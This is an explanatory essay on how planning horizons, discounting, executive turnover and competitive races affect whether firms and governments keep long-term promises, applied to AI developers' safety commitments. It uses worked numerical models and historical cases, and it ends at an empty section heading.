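# Planning horizons of firms and governments during rapid technological change, and what they mean for AI safety commitments

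## What a planning horizon is and how it is measured

An organisation's planning horizon is how far into the future its plans reach. The same organisation can have several. A city, for example, may set its budget one year at a time and plan its water supply thirty years ahead. Scholars of management, finance and politics have studied these horizons for decades, mostly because they suspected that firms and governments neglect the distant future. A more specific question is whether organisations stop looking far ahead when technology changes fast, and whether their long-term promises suffer.

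Companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems have published safety frameworks, which are policies on how they will test their models for dangerous abilities and what they will do if they find any. Governments have written rules meant to bind those companies for years. Each of these is a commitment, meaning a public promise to do or not do something in the future.

A commitment is credible to the extent that others have reason to expect the promiser to keep it. Economists can sometimes infer a government's credibility from interest rates, because lenders who doubt its promise to hold down inflation charge more. Companies' safety promises are rarely reflected in a market price, so researchers tend to look at how often the same organisation or similar ones have kept their word. This is a rough guide, because an organisation that promised only easy things will have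 a good record.

### Four lengths of time

"Horizon" can mean at least four things: how far plans reach, how far ahead managers trust their forecasts, how long investments last, and how long decision-makers stay in their jobs. A company can write a ten-year plan, trust the first two years of it, buy machines that will last five, and have a chief executive who leaves in three. When someone reports that horizons have shortened, it matters which of these they measured.

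Researchers measure the horizons of plans and forecasts mostly by asking managers. *Presidential Address* (Graham, 2022) draws on surveys of finance chiefs that Duke University has run since the 1990s. Many companies write five-year plans, and some write ten-year plans, but they build their spending budgets on the first year or two. The finance chiefs considered only about two years of those plans reliable. A study of planning documents alone would miss this shorter, reliable horizon.

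A manager's answer to a survey may not match what the firm does. Some answers also depend on memory. In 2018, the Duke researchers asked finance chiefs how far ahead they could plan reliably five years earlier, to find out whether the reliable horizon had changed. The comparison therefore depends on how well they remembered 2013.

An organisation's investment horizon, which is how long it expects its investments to last or take to pay back, can be estimated from its accounts. *Explaining temporal orientation* (Souder and Bromiley, 2012) estimates it from depreciation figures, and *Does Investing in the Long Term Pay Off for Firms?* (Souder, Bromiley and colleagues, 2017) explains the method in plain terms. A firm that buys a machine must state how long it expects to use it, and it then spreads the cost over those years as depreciation. About 80% of US manufacturers charge the same amount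 every year, so dividing the cost by the yearly charge gives the expected life. For example, a firm with equipment that cost $600 million and a yearly charge of $100 million expects its equipment to last six years on average.

The length of a firm's planning horizon is informative mainly in comparison with others in its industry, because fifteen years is short for an oil refiner but long for an electronics maker.

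Useful life is also the company's own estimate, and companies facing much the same technology can move it in opposite directions. Cooper (2026), in *Hyperscaler depreciation*, recounts that in early 2025 Amazon cut the assumed life of some of its equipment from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development. In the same weeks Meta (2025) raised the life of certain servers and network equipment to 5.5 years, and expected the change to lower its 2025 depreciation by about $2.9 billion. Cooper thinks both can be right, because companies replace the same kind of server on different schedules. Critics, including the investor Michael Burry, suspect that companies use long lives to raise reported profits. Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, calculates that a $40,000 chip costs $10,000 a year over four years and $5,000 a year over eight, though nothing real has changed. He adds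 that a chip can be economically obsolete while it still runs.

A change in the useful life a company assigns to equipment in its accounts may reflect a change in how far ahead it plans, a new replacement schedule, or a wish to report higher earnings. The big cloud companies raised the useful lives of their servers from three or four years to five or six while AI hardware was improving quickly. These figures alone don't show that rapid change lengthened the companies' planning horizons.

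The method also covers only equipment that a firm owns. It leaves out research, training and staff, and it measures little of what an AI developer does if the developer rents its computing power. Some researchers use spending on research and development (R&D) instead, reasoning that research takes a long time to produce returns. Souder and colleagues object that other scholars interpret the same spending as a sign of appetite for risk, technological opportunity or an effort to stand out from competitors. Other researchers analyze what managers say. Kabanoff and Keegan, in *Strategic Short-termism as an Issue of Top-Teams' Temporal Orientation*, used a computer to count references to time by the top teams of 1,653 listed Australian firms between 1992 and 2005. Such counts measure attention, but managers can talk about the long term while investing for the short term.

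Time in post is the easiest of the four to observe after the fact and the hardest to interpret. Decisions depend on how long the decision-maker expects to remain, so Antia, Pantzalis and Park (2010), in *CEO decision horizon and firm performance*, built a measure of a chief executive's expected tenure and found that shorter expected tenure went with lower company valuations. Reilly, Souder and Ranucci (2016), in *Time Horizon of Investments in the Resource Allocation Process*, a review of nearly 130 articles, report that most authors assume a chief executive's horizon is short on arrival, when quick successes help, then longer, then short again near retirement. On that assumption, two executives who have each served three years may have quite different horizons if only one is near retirement. The review *CEO tenure* reports that studies have linked longer tenure to better company performance,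 to worse performance, and to performance that first rises and then falls.

Turnover is the rate at which an organisation replaces the people who hold a post or carry out a promise. It covers more than the chief executive's tenure, since the engineer who runs a safety test can leave while the chief executive stays. For governments, the nearest equivalent is how long a minister or cabinet can expect to stay in office, which elections limit and a crisis can cut short.

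### Discounting

Another way to gauge how much an organisation cares about the future is the rate of return it requires. A payment of 100 due in ten years is worth less than 100 today, because money in hand can earn a return in the meantime. At 5% a year, 61.39 invested now grows to 100 in ten years, so the payment is worth 61.39 today. At 15%, it is worth only 24.72. In general, an amount F due in t years is worth F/(1 + r)^t today, where r is the yearly rate.

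Because the discount rate compounds, raising it reduces the present value of distant payments most. If the 100 came in two years instead of ten, it would be worth 90.70 today at 5% and 75.61 at 15%. Moving from the lower rate to the higher one cuts the value of the two-year payment by about a sixth and that of the ten-year payment by about three fifths. A firm that discounts heavily will therefore tend to pick projects that pay soon, even if nobody in the firm has decided to think short-term.

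Graham's surveys suggest that many firms discount heavily. Companies set their hurdle rate, the minimum return they require from a project, at about 15% on average, but estimate their cost of capital at about 9%. Suppose a project costs 40 today and returns 100 in ten years, a return of 9.6% a year. Discounted at 9%, the future payment is worth 42.24 today, which makes the project worth doing, but at 15% the payment is worth only 24.72 and the firm turns the project down.

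The hurdle rate is an imprecise measure of a firm's horizon, though, and it changes slowly. Average hurdle rates moved by only two or three percentage points over 35 years, while market interest rates fell by about ten. One executive told Graham that the rate was "sacred" at her company because a fixed number gave middle managers a clear benchmark. Firms change their hurdle rates so rarely that the rates cannot show whether a burst of new technology has changed how far ahead firms look.

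Firms also raise their discount rates for reasons that have little to do with time, such as a shortage of management attention or a margin for forecasting errors. The rate can include risk as well. Discounting at 15% instead of 5% has the same effect as keeping the 5% rate and assuming an almost 9% chance each year that the payment is lost. Outsiders who see only the 15% cannot tell whether the firm is impatient or worried about risk. A long payback period does not always mean high risk. Souder and colleagues give the example of energy-efficient lighting, which may take years to pay for itself but carries very little risk.

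### How researchers measure fast change

Turbulence is fast, hard-to-predict change in an organisation's technology, market or politics. Researchers have good measures of its speed but weaker measures of its unpredictability.

Product life cycles, or how long products sell before better ones replace them, are the most direct measure of how fast an industry changes. Reilly and colleagues use "industry velocity" for the pace that product and asset lives set in an industry, and "clock speed" for the pressure that competitors put on one another to launch new products sooner. Research intensity, the share of sales that firms spend on R&D, is a common substitute when product data are unavailable. Some of these measures are also used for horizons. Short-lived assets can be evidence of both a fast industry and a short investment horizon, and R&D spending can indicate a fast industry in one study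 and patience in another. A researcher who used the same figure for both would find a link between change and horizons only because the two measures were the same.

The other approach is to ask managers how fast-changing and unpredictable they find their market. Their answers can differ from the product data without being wrong. If a supplier releases a new chip every two years on schedule, product lives are short, but buyers can plan for each release and may call the market calm. Managers in an industry with long-lived products may find their market chaotic while regulators are rewriting the rules.

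Managers also misjudge uncertainty and the reasons for their results. In studies that Graham cites, finance chiefs gave ranges for future stock market returns that should have contained the outcome 80% of the time but did so only about 30% of the time. When Graham asked why revenue had differed from forecast, 64% of those who had beaten the forecast credited their own firm, while 62% of those who had fallen short blamed the market. Managers will therefore probably report more "turbulence" in a questionnaire sent after a bad year than in one sent after a good year, regardless of how technology changed.

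Managers act on the change they perceive, so perceived change is a better guide than measured change to whether they will shorten their plans. Measured change is more useful for judging whether they had good reason to.

### A short horizon is not always short-termism

Short-termism means giving up larger long-run value for smaller early gains. Wiersema, Koo and colleagues, in *Corporate Short-Termism*, define it as a managerial preference for the short term that undermines the firm's long-term interests. Reilly and colleagues add the condition that managers knowingly pass up good long-term opportunities. Under either definition, showing that a firm is short-termist requires evidence of what it gave up, which the length of its planning horizon does not provide.

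Short horizons are often sensible. Souder, Reilly and colleagues (2016), in *A Behavioral Understanding of Investment Horizon and Firm Performance*, point out that short-lived equipment usually costs less up front and lets a firm upgrade more often, which helps when equipment is likely to become obsolete before it wears out. AI chips fit this description. A small trial investment can also look short-sighted, even though its purpose is to find out whether a much larger and longer one is worth making. In *Corporate Timeline*, FCLTGlobal put the average investment horizon of public companies at five years and seven months in 2018, about a year less than in 2009. It cautioned that the fall need not mean bad behaviour, because horizons often follow the lives of the assets companies buy.

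Horizons can also be too long. Souder and colleagues compared US manufacturers between 1991 and 2011 with their industry peers. Predicted return on assets was below 1% for firms whose horizons were at least four years shorter than their industry's average, 3% for firms near the average, and 4.5% for firms five years above it. It peaked at eight years above the average. More than 95% of the firms had horizons shorter than that, in the range where a longer horizon went with a higher return.

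This is some of the best evidence that many firms look less far ahead than they should, but it is correlational. Souder and Bromiley earlier found that firms buy more durable equipment when they perform well against their own targets, so the link may exist partly because higher profits lengthen firms' horizons. I also would not apply the eight-year figure to AI.

The sample consists of manufacturers, many in industries where a machine stays useful for fifteen years, but a server kept eight years longer than the industry norm would no longer be useful.

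### The claim in two steps

People who worry that fast change leads to broken promises assume both that turbulence shortens planning horizons and that organisations with short horizons break long-term promises. Either assumption can be false while the other is true.

Rapid technological change may have no effect on planning horizons, or it may lengthen some and shorten others. A cloud company can lease a data centre for decades and fill it with servers it expects to replace in five years. Rapid change may even lead the company to invest further ahead, if it expects whoever builds first to keep the market.

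An organisation with a short planning horizon may still keep its promises. A law or contract can force it to, and some promises are profitable within a year, as when customers refuse to buy a product without a safety test. Organisations with long horizons break promises too. However far ahead an organisation plans, a promise worth making today may not be worth keeping when it falls due, a problem economists call time inconsistency.

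Rapid technological change could also lead to broken promises without shortening anyone's planning horizon. A company that has promised to run a particular test on every new model may drop the test once every model passes and the results are no longer informative. A correlation between rapid change and broken promises therefore cannot establish that short horizons are the cause.

It also matters which horizon is meant. A commitment due in four years falls within a five-year plan but beyond a two-year reliable horizon, and the executive who signed it may have left by then. Someone who checks planning documents could therefore find no problem where someone who looks at executive tenure finds a serious one.

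There is little direct evidence linking short horizons to promises. *How to shift managers' focus from short-term profit to long-term social impact*, from the Swiss business school IMD, comes fairly close. It analysed the language of annual reports from 1,665 US companies between 2000 and 2012, and found that firms whose managers had a short-term focus tended to invest less in social and environmental initiatives and often used them to manage impressions. That fits the idea that short horizons make public commitments hollow, but the study inferred horizons from wording and looked at spending on good causes, not at whether companies kept dated promises.

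## The view that fast change shortens horizons and so breaks promises

In their speech *The Short Long*, Haldane and Davies (2011) trace the worry that people neglect the future to nineteenth-century economists such as Jevons and Marshall. Haldane, then the Bank of England's executive director for financial stability, and Davies added technology to this old complaint. They suggested that faster information had shortened people's attention spans and the time they take over decisions, and that people were also staying in jobs and marriages for less time. They feared that investors were changing in the same way.

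Haldane and Davies tested only the part of this view about investors. From the share prices of 624 British and American companies, they estimated whether investors marked down distant payments by more than interest rates and risk could justify. They found no sign of this for 1985–1994, but for 1995–2004 investors marked payments down by roughly an extra 6% for every year of delay. The extra markdown was among the largest in information technology, as one would expect if fast change were to blame, but it was larger still in materials. The Institute of Economic Affairs' *Are financial markets ‘short-termist’?* argues that Haldane and Davies assumed savers want the same interest rate however long they invest. If savers want a higher rate for tying up their money for longer, that would explain some of the apparent short-sightedness.

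FCLTGlobal, a non-profit group of companies and institutional investors that promotes long-term management, links shorter horizons to fast change more directly. Its *Insights from FCLT Summit 2026* (2026) describes technology, capital flows and policy as moving at a pace that challenges "traditional long-term planning". Participants thought AI had made it much harder to judge which companies would survive. According to the group's *FCLTCompass 2025 Report* (2025), corporate investment horizons fell by 5% in 2024 because companies wanted to stay flexible amid geopolitical, technological and economic uncertainty. Dividends and share buybacks grew by 9% that year, while capital spending and research grew by about 3%.

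That fall is weaker evidence than it looks. FCLTGlobal gives each use of money a typical length and averages them, so a year of heavy buybacks lowers the figure regardless of how far ahead managers were planning. It also attributes part of the fall to technology companies replacing factory owners in the share index it uses. The growth in capital spending and research came largely from technology and finance companies investing in AI, so some of the companies closest to the fast change were spending more on the future.

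Writers on AI have made a similar argument about stock-market listings. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026, and OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks* predicts that both will come under "quarterly earnings pressure", which has historically pushed technology firms toward growth at any cost. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, urges investors to test whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Sarah Kreps of Cornell University expects the real test to come when public benefit "becomes costly". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, takes the opposite view. He said on listing day that the company had been obsessed with safety from the start, according to NPR's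 *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). By early December Anthropic had been public for little more than two weeks, so these are still forecasts.

None of these writers explains in much detail how faster change would lead an organisation to break its promises. Economists have described three mechanisms that could cause this: uncertainty makes waiting more valuable, obsolescence makes distant rewards less likely, and people who expect to leave bear few of the later consequences.

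### Waiting is worth more when the future is uncertain

A firm that can delay an investment holds what economists call a real option. It resembles a financial option, which is the right, but not the duty, to buy something later at a set price. The firm uses up the option when it invests, because it cannot get its money back if the market worsens. *Investment under Uncertainty* (Dixit and Pindyck, 1994) sets out the theory at book length, and *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) gives a small example.

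A factory costs $800 and will make one widget a year forever, at no running cost. Widgets sell for $100 today. Next year the price will either rise to $150 or fall to $50, with equal odds, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10%, the factory's expected output is worth $1,100 today, so building now yields an expected profit of $300. But a firm that waits a year can see the new price and build only if it has risen. The factory would then be worth $1,650 and the profit would be $850. An even chance of $850 is worth $425, or $386 in today's money, so the firm does better by waiting, even though building now is profitable.

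Waiting is better here because the price might move so far. If it could only move to $125 or $75, the average price would be the same, but the factory would pay for itself either way. Waiting would then be worth only $273, and the firm should build at once. Using more general models, McDonald and Siegel (1982) found in *The Value of Waiting to Invest* that it can be best to wait until a project's benefits are twice its cost.

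Companies in volatile industries may also have more of these options to protect. *Irreversible Investment, Capacity Choice, and the Value of the Firm* (Pindyck, 1986) cites estimates for 15 firms. By these estimates, existing capital made up a fifth to a third of market value in electronics and computers, but more than half in tyres and food. The rest was the value of opportunities to grow later.

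A long-term promise is like the factory because it also limits later choices. A developer that promises never to release a certain kind of model can't wait to decide until it knows more. The theory therefore explains why firms in turbulent industries might make fewer promises, or shorter and vaguer ones. It explains less about why they would break promises they have already made, though dropping a promise does give a firm back its freedom to choose, and that freedom is worth more when the future is uncertain.

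Pindyck adds that waiting is valuable only if the investment is hard to reverse and the firm is able to delay, which it may not be if a competitor could take the market first. This could explain why AI companies make enormous long-term investments in such an uncertain field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's stock-market filing, puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. But a company that can withdraw a safety promise by publishing a new policy gives up little freedom by making it, so it has little reason to wait.

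Broken promises can also shorten horizons. Pindyck concluded that stable and credible policy may do more for investment than tax incentives. At FCLTGlobal's 2026 summit, participants cited investors who had built long-term positions in American renewable energy around policies that then changed sharply. "Tax incentives are always reversed," one participant said. A researcher who finds short horizons and broken promises together therefore cannot assume that the short horizons came first.

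### New technology can make later rewards disappear

Fast change also makes an investment more likely to become obsolete before it pays off. Suppose a project will pay 100 in five years unless a better technology replaces it first. Before accounting for interest, the expected payment is about 77 if the chance of replacement is 5% a year, and about 33 if it is 20% a year. A firm that turns down the project in the second case may have judged it correctly.

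The rewards for keeping a promise can become obsolete in the same way. A company that promised to monitor a particular model for ten years will probably earn little trust by continuing after its customers have moved on to newer models.

Heavy discounting can be a reasonable allowance for obsolescence, or it can be the mistake that Haldane and Davies describe. They compare a project that pays $28 a year in years six to ten with one that pays $16 a year in years one to five. Properly discounted, the later payments are worth $73 today and the earlier ones $63. An investor who wrongly takes off an extra 5% for each year of delay values them at $49 and $55, and so picks the worse project. But if there were a 5% chance each year of losing the remaining payments, those lower values would be correct and the investor would be right to pick the earlier payments. Pushing firms to look further ahead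 helps when the extra discount is a mistake and wastes money when it reflects a real risk.

Fear of obsolescence doesn't always shorten horizons. Some participants at FCLTGlobal's summit were drawn to longer-lasting assets, such as utilities and physical infrastructure, because new technology is less likely to displace them. They called these HALO assets ("heavy asset, low obsolescence").

### People who expect to leave bear few of the later costs

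An organisation may last for decades while the person making its decisions expects to leave in three years. An executive who cancels a safety programme gets credit for this year's savings, and if the harm appears in five years, a successor has to deal with it. Even an executive who cares about the harm may cancel the programme if bonuses, promotions and reputation depend mostly on results during the executive's own time in the job.

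Executives who keep shares in the company after leaving still lose money if a broken promise later damages it. Haldane and Davies therefore list deferred pay among the possible remedies, along with clawback, which lets a company take back pay already awarded, and extra votes for long-term shareholders. Shares give weaker protection if investors undervalue the distant future, because a cost ten years away then barely lowers today's share price. Haldane and Davies thought that paying executives partly in the company's riskier debt might work better than paying them in shares.

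### A model of keeping or breaking a promise

A small model shows how these mechanisms affect a promise. Breaking the promise saves a one-time amount K now. Keeping it brings a benefit b, such as the trust of customers and regulators, in every later year, and breaking it ends that benefit for good.

How much the later benefits count depends on two numbers. The first, δ, measures patience: if δ is 0.95, a benefit next year is worth 95% as much as the same benefit today. The other, h, is the chance each year that the decision-maker will no longer be there to enjoy it. Together they give the effective discount factor, β = δ(1 − h), which is the weight the decision-maker puts on next year's benefit. The benefit in the year after that has a weight of β², and so on, so all the later benefits add up to

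b·β + b·β² + b·β³ + … = b·β/(1 − β).

The decision-maker keeps the promise if K is no larger than this sum. With δ = 0.95 and b = 1, the results are:

| Yearly chance of no longer being there (h) | Effective discount factor (β) | Largest saving resisted (K) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.903 | 9.3 |
| 10% | 0.855 | 5.9 |
| 20% | 0.760 | 3.2 |
| 30% | 0.665 | 2.0 |

Someone who could save 5 by breaking the promise would keep it if h were 5% or 10% and break it if h were 20% or 30%, even though the saving, the benefit and the person's patience are the same in every case.

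Obsolescence shortens horizons much as departure does. If a decision-maker has a 5% chance of leaving each year, the largest saving they would give up to keep a promise is 9.3. Adding a 20% chance each year that the technology moves on and the benefit of keeping the promise ends lowers that figure to 2.6.

The model also shows why deferred pay might help. Suppose a decision-maker has a 30% chance of leaving each year, but a lasting stake in the company would still bring them half the benefit after they left. The largest saving they would resist rises from 2.0 to about 10.5, which is more than someone with a 5% chance of leaving each year would resist without a stake. A stake that lasted only a few years would raise it less.

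Impatience and the chance of leaving are as hard to tell apart here as impatience and risk are in a discount rate. A δ of 0.70 with a 5% chance of leaving gives the same β as a δ of 0.95 with a 30% chance. The model also holds K and b fixed, although fast change could alter either. A rival about to release a better product raises K, and if nobody notices the breach, b is zero and no horizon is long enough to make keeping the promise worthwhile.

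### What the view predicts and what would count against it

If the view is right, then among companies that would save similar amounts by breaking their promises, those with shorter horizons and faster turnover should break more of them. A company's horizon should shorten before the company breaks its promise. Promises that cost money now and bring rewards much later should be broken most often. Deferred pay, longer terms of office and more patient shareholders should make promises more reliable.

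The view would be hard to defend if organisations with long horizons broke their promises just as often in similar circumstances. It would also be weakened if organisations broke promises after new competitors arrived, while horizons and tenures stayed the same. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a model in which that could happen. "The more firms you have, the riskier the race becomes," says Dziuda, an associate professor at the University of Chicago who worked on it. In the keep-or-break model, extra rivals would raise K, and organisations would break promises even if everyone were as patient as before and expected to stay as long.

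Supporters of this view also need to decide in advance which horizon they mean. FCLTGlobal reports that most of the more than one thousand executives and directors in a McKinsey survey thought short-term pressure was growing. But it acknowledges that chief executives' tenures and the time investors hold shares had both risen since 2009. Someone who chose between these measures afterwards could find support for the view in almost any result.

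Anthropic is an awkward case for this view. Mowshowitz says its founders can control the company more or less indefinitely through a special class of share, so they are unlikely to lose control. Yet he also reads the filing as saying that Anthropic will not slow down alone, and that it will lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to speed up its own AI research. In the model, even a founder with no chance of leaving would keep a promise only if breaking it saved at most 19, and K may be much larger for a company that expects to lose its whole business. On 30 November, a month after Mowshowitz wrote, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. That fits the view better, since a founder with a secure position gave something up to slow down. But a six-week delay is minor compared with losing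 the business, so it is weak evidence of what the founders would do if keeping a promise meant giving up far more.

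## The view that promises fail for lack of enforcement

A competing view is that planning horizons matter much less than enforcement. On this view, an organisation breaks a promise when nothing holds it to the promise and a competitor would gain from its restraint, however far ahead it plans. This could be why Anthropic might refuse to slow down alone, which short horizons do not easily explain because its founders have secure control.

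### Why patient people break promises

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that a well-informed government with the public's interests at heart can still be unable to keep its word. In their simplest example, it is best for nobody to build houses on a flood plain, but once people have built them, it is best for the government to pay for dams and levees. The government can announce that it will never pay, but builders know that it will change its mind once families live there, so they build anyway and the government pays. A law against building on the plain would have avoided the expense.

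Kydland and Prescott wrote that the bad result is "not due to myopia". Once the houses are built, paying for levees is the right choice, and the government has considered all its later consequences. The officials have no reason to consider that builders foresaw their decision and acted on it years earlier. More patient officials would probably decide the same way, unless they had other flood plains to protect and refused to pay once so that builders elsewhere would believe them.

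Patents raise the same problem. Once an invention exists, the public gains if everyone may copy it, but inventors would invent less if they expected this. Governments therefore set the length of patents in law instead of deciding each case afterwards. Patent law is a commitment device, an arrangement that changes the promiser's choice when a promise falls due by penalizing a breach or making it difficult.

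### Binding a king

A ruler who can change the law is harder to bind. In 1617 James I of England borrowed about £100,000 in London for one year at 10%. He paid the first year's interest, refused to repay the loan and made the lenders renew it. They waited until 1628 for their money.

North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, describe two ways a ruler can make promises credible. The ruler can build a record of responsible behaviour or submit to rules that leave no room to break them. They had "very seldom" seen the first. A ruler who wants to borrow again has a reason to repay, but one whose survival is at stake in a war discounts the future heavily, so default becomes attractive. They thus agree that short horizons break promises, but their remedy is an institution that binds the ruler when the ruler's horizon is short.

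After the Glorious Revolution of 1688, the Crown needed Parliament's consent to change the terms of a loan, and it could no longer dismiss judges at will. Parliament set aside particular taxes to pay the interest on each new long-term loan. Since Parliament represented the wealthy, lenders gained a veto over default. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, while the interest rate on long-term loans fell from 14% in the early 1690s to 3% in the 1730s.

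Parliament also agreed to raise enough tax to put the government on a sound financial footing, so some of the fall in interest rates may reflect the government's greater ability to pay rather than tighter limits on its power. *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?* examines whether the settlement changed the course of politics or merely summed up changes that had already happened. Lenders could also refuse the next loan, an advantage the public lacks with an AI company's safety promises.

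### Racing with a rival

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − e, where e measures enmity, so at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

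Suppose there are n teams and none knows its own capability or any other team's. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s·e. The cut also adds ε to the chance of disaster if the team wins, which it does with probability 1/n. Teams stop cutting when the expected gain equals the expected loss, at s = μ/(e·n). If μ/(e·n) is 1 or more, they choose full safety.

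With μ and enmity (e) both at 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. If enmity falls by half, two teams take full precautions, while five still face a 60% chance of disaster. Every team would be better off if all were more careful, but no team gains by being more careful alone. The model has a single race and no discounting of the future, so impatience plays no part in the result.

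Armstrong and his co-authors also found that information makes the race more dangerous, raising the risk from 50% to 67% when two teams know each other's capabilities. In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) found that rivals compete less when they learn they are far apart and harder when they learn they are close.

Real developers can also watch each other and change course. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can adjust their speed at every moment while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. Both firms risk a common disaster whenever the leader gets ahead of that knowledge. If the risk is low, both race. If it is high, a leader gains by slowing for a while even when its rival never slows, so an endless race is not stable. In between, either racing or restraint can last,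 depending on what each firm expects of the other. In one example, a leader that slows against a rival determined to race earns about 1.5% less than it would by racing, although both firms would prefer to slow together. The fear of setting off a race can then enforce restraint without any law. This works less well if firms can hide their progress, because one can build a lead before the other notices.

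*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) estimates how much of AI labs' haste comes from competition. In its scenario, three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates coding to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A shared rule on research would stretch this to 69 months and cut the chance to about 4%. One lab slowing down alone would achieve much less. Impatience, together with each lab's neglect of the danger it creates for the others, accounts for less than a tenth of the haste. Gan assumes the racing speed and attributes to competition whatever the other causes leave unexplained, so the calculation shows only how strong competition must be if labs race that fast.

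There is a little evidence from real people. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which 338 participants raced in pairs. An unsafe move took a player 1.5 steps forward instead of 1, but raised that player's chance of a setback at the end. Players chose unsafe moves about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%. They chose them more often after their opponent had done so, and also tended to choose them more often when they were behind. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their planned tests had found nothing, so other experimenters need to repeat the result. The risk also fell only on the player who took it, whereas an AI disaster could hit everyone.

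### Adding a rival to the keep-or-break model

In the keep-or-break model, a more patient firm resists larger temptations. A rival can reverse that. Suppose that breaking the promise also raises the firm's chance of winning a lasting lead by Δp, and that the lead is worth v a year. Breaking the promise then costs the firm b a year in lost trust but brings in Δp·v a year on average. The firm keeps the promise only if

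K ≤ (b − Δp·v)·β/(1 − β).

With δ = 0.95, b = 1 and v = 20, the largest saving that the firm would give up to keep its promise is:

| Yearly chance of no longer being there (h) | No chance of a lead (Δp = 0) | Δp = 0.02 | Δp = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.3 | 5.6 | −9.3 |
| 10% | 5.9 | 3.5 | −5.9 |
| 20% | 3.2 | 1.9 | −3.2 |
| 30% | 2.0 | 1.2 | −2.0 |

A negative figure means that the firm would break the promise even if it had to pay to do so. When Δp is 0.1, the bracket in the formula is −1. A decision-maker with a 5% yearly chance of leaving would then pay up to 9.3 to break the promise, while one with a 30% chance would pay only up to 2.0. The one less likely to leave is more tempted because a lead, like trust, brings benefits over many years. At Δp = 0.05, the benefits of the lead and of trust cancel, so the horizon makes no difference.

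Longer terms of office and deferred pay would therefore make broken promises more likely when the possible lead is large. A large enough penalty would help. If the firm could also save 5 by breaking the promise, an immediate penalty would have to be at least 14.3 to deter the patient decision-maker and 7.0 to deter the impatient one.

### What the result depends on

The reversal happens only when the winner's prize is large. If the lead were worth 5 a year instead of 20, the bracket would be +0.5 and patience would help again. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about states: the smaller the winner's advantage, the less severe a catastrophe has to be for a mutual pause to be in both sides' interest. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that people may overestimate the benefits of winning. Firms could also shrink the prize.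 *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explores a pledge by developers to give away part of any extremely large profits, though this pledge would need enforcing too.

The rival's response matters as much. If the rival saw the breach and matched it at once, Δp would be close to zero and there would be little to gain. Gan finds that labs would slow to the pace of a common rule if all of them published their findings immediately, since none could get ahead. But if the rival is going to race anyway, keeping the promise gives it the lead. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) describes AI companies as in this position, because each can slow only itself.

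Rivals sometimes reach agreements. The same work notes that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to let each other inspect their missile sites. *The IAEA Solution* describes a pact that needs no outside enforcer: the country that is behind gives up one kind of technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Competition law may be an obstacle to agreements between companies, as Felstead (2025) notes in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*.

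The extended model also leaves out the risk of a shared disaster. If breaking the promise exposed the firm to an average loss of 1.5 a year from such a disaster, the bracket would rise from −1 to +0.5. Fudenberg and Koh find that greater patience favours restraint, the opposite of the last column in the table, because the worst risks come late in a race and a patient firm gives them more weight. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) instead finds that players race however large the catastrophe is, because they suffer it whoever causes it. The two models differ on whether a firm that holds back makes the disaster less likely or merely lets someone else cause it.

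### Predictions, and a reply

If this view is right, unenforced promises should break under rivalry whether the promiser's horizon is long or short, and longer tenures should do little to prevent this. The breaks should tend to come when a competitor gains ground. Enforced promises should survive a change of leader, because the penalty or veto remains after the person who made the promise leaves. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, provides for safety audits but sets no penalties and no limit on speed. Supporters of this view would expect, as Gan does, that it will do little to slow the signatories.

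Unenforced promises that lasted for years despite strong pressure from rivals would count against this view. So would enforced promises that lapsed whenever a new leader arrived, or a clear difference in how well patient and impatient firms kept their promises when they faced the same rivals and the same lack of penalties.

Some evidence from elections fits the prediction about leaders' short horizons. Jacques, in *Electoral competition and the party politics of public investments*, studied party manifestos in wealthy democracies and found that parties with a better chance of entering office devoted more space to technology and infrastructure. Where institutions tightly constrained the executive, however, competition for office had no effect on the investments that parties proposed. Manifestos record only proposals, so this does not show that governments kept their promises.

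People who blame broken promises on short horizons can reasonably reply that patient actors are the ones who build enforcement. A firm or government that expects to be around for decades has more reason to accept a binding law now, so a promise that seems to last because of a law may last because those who accepted the law were patient.

The English case only partly supports the view that commitment devices depend on patience. The wealth holders in Parliament did want lasting security for their property, but North and Weingast stress that this group forced the new institutions on the Crown, often violently. William III had an immediate reason to accept them, because they gave him money for a war with France. A promiser with an urgent need can therefore agree to be bound without being patient. The best test of whether a device or a leader's patience sustains a promise is what happens when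 an impatient leader inherits the device from a patient one. If the promise lasts, the device was sustaining it.

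## The view that promises about fast-moving technology should be revisable

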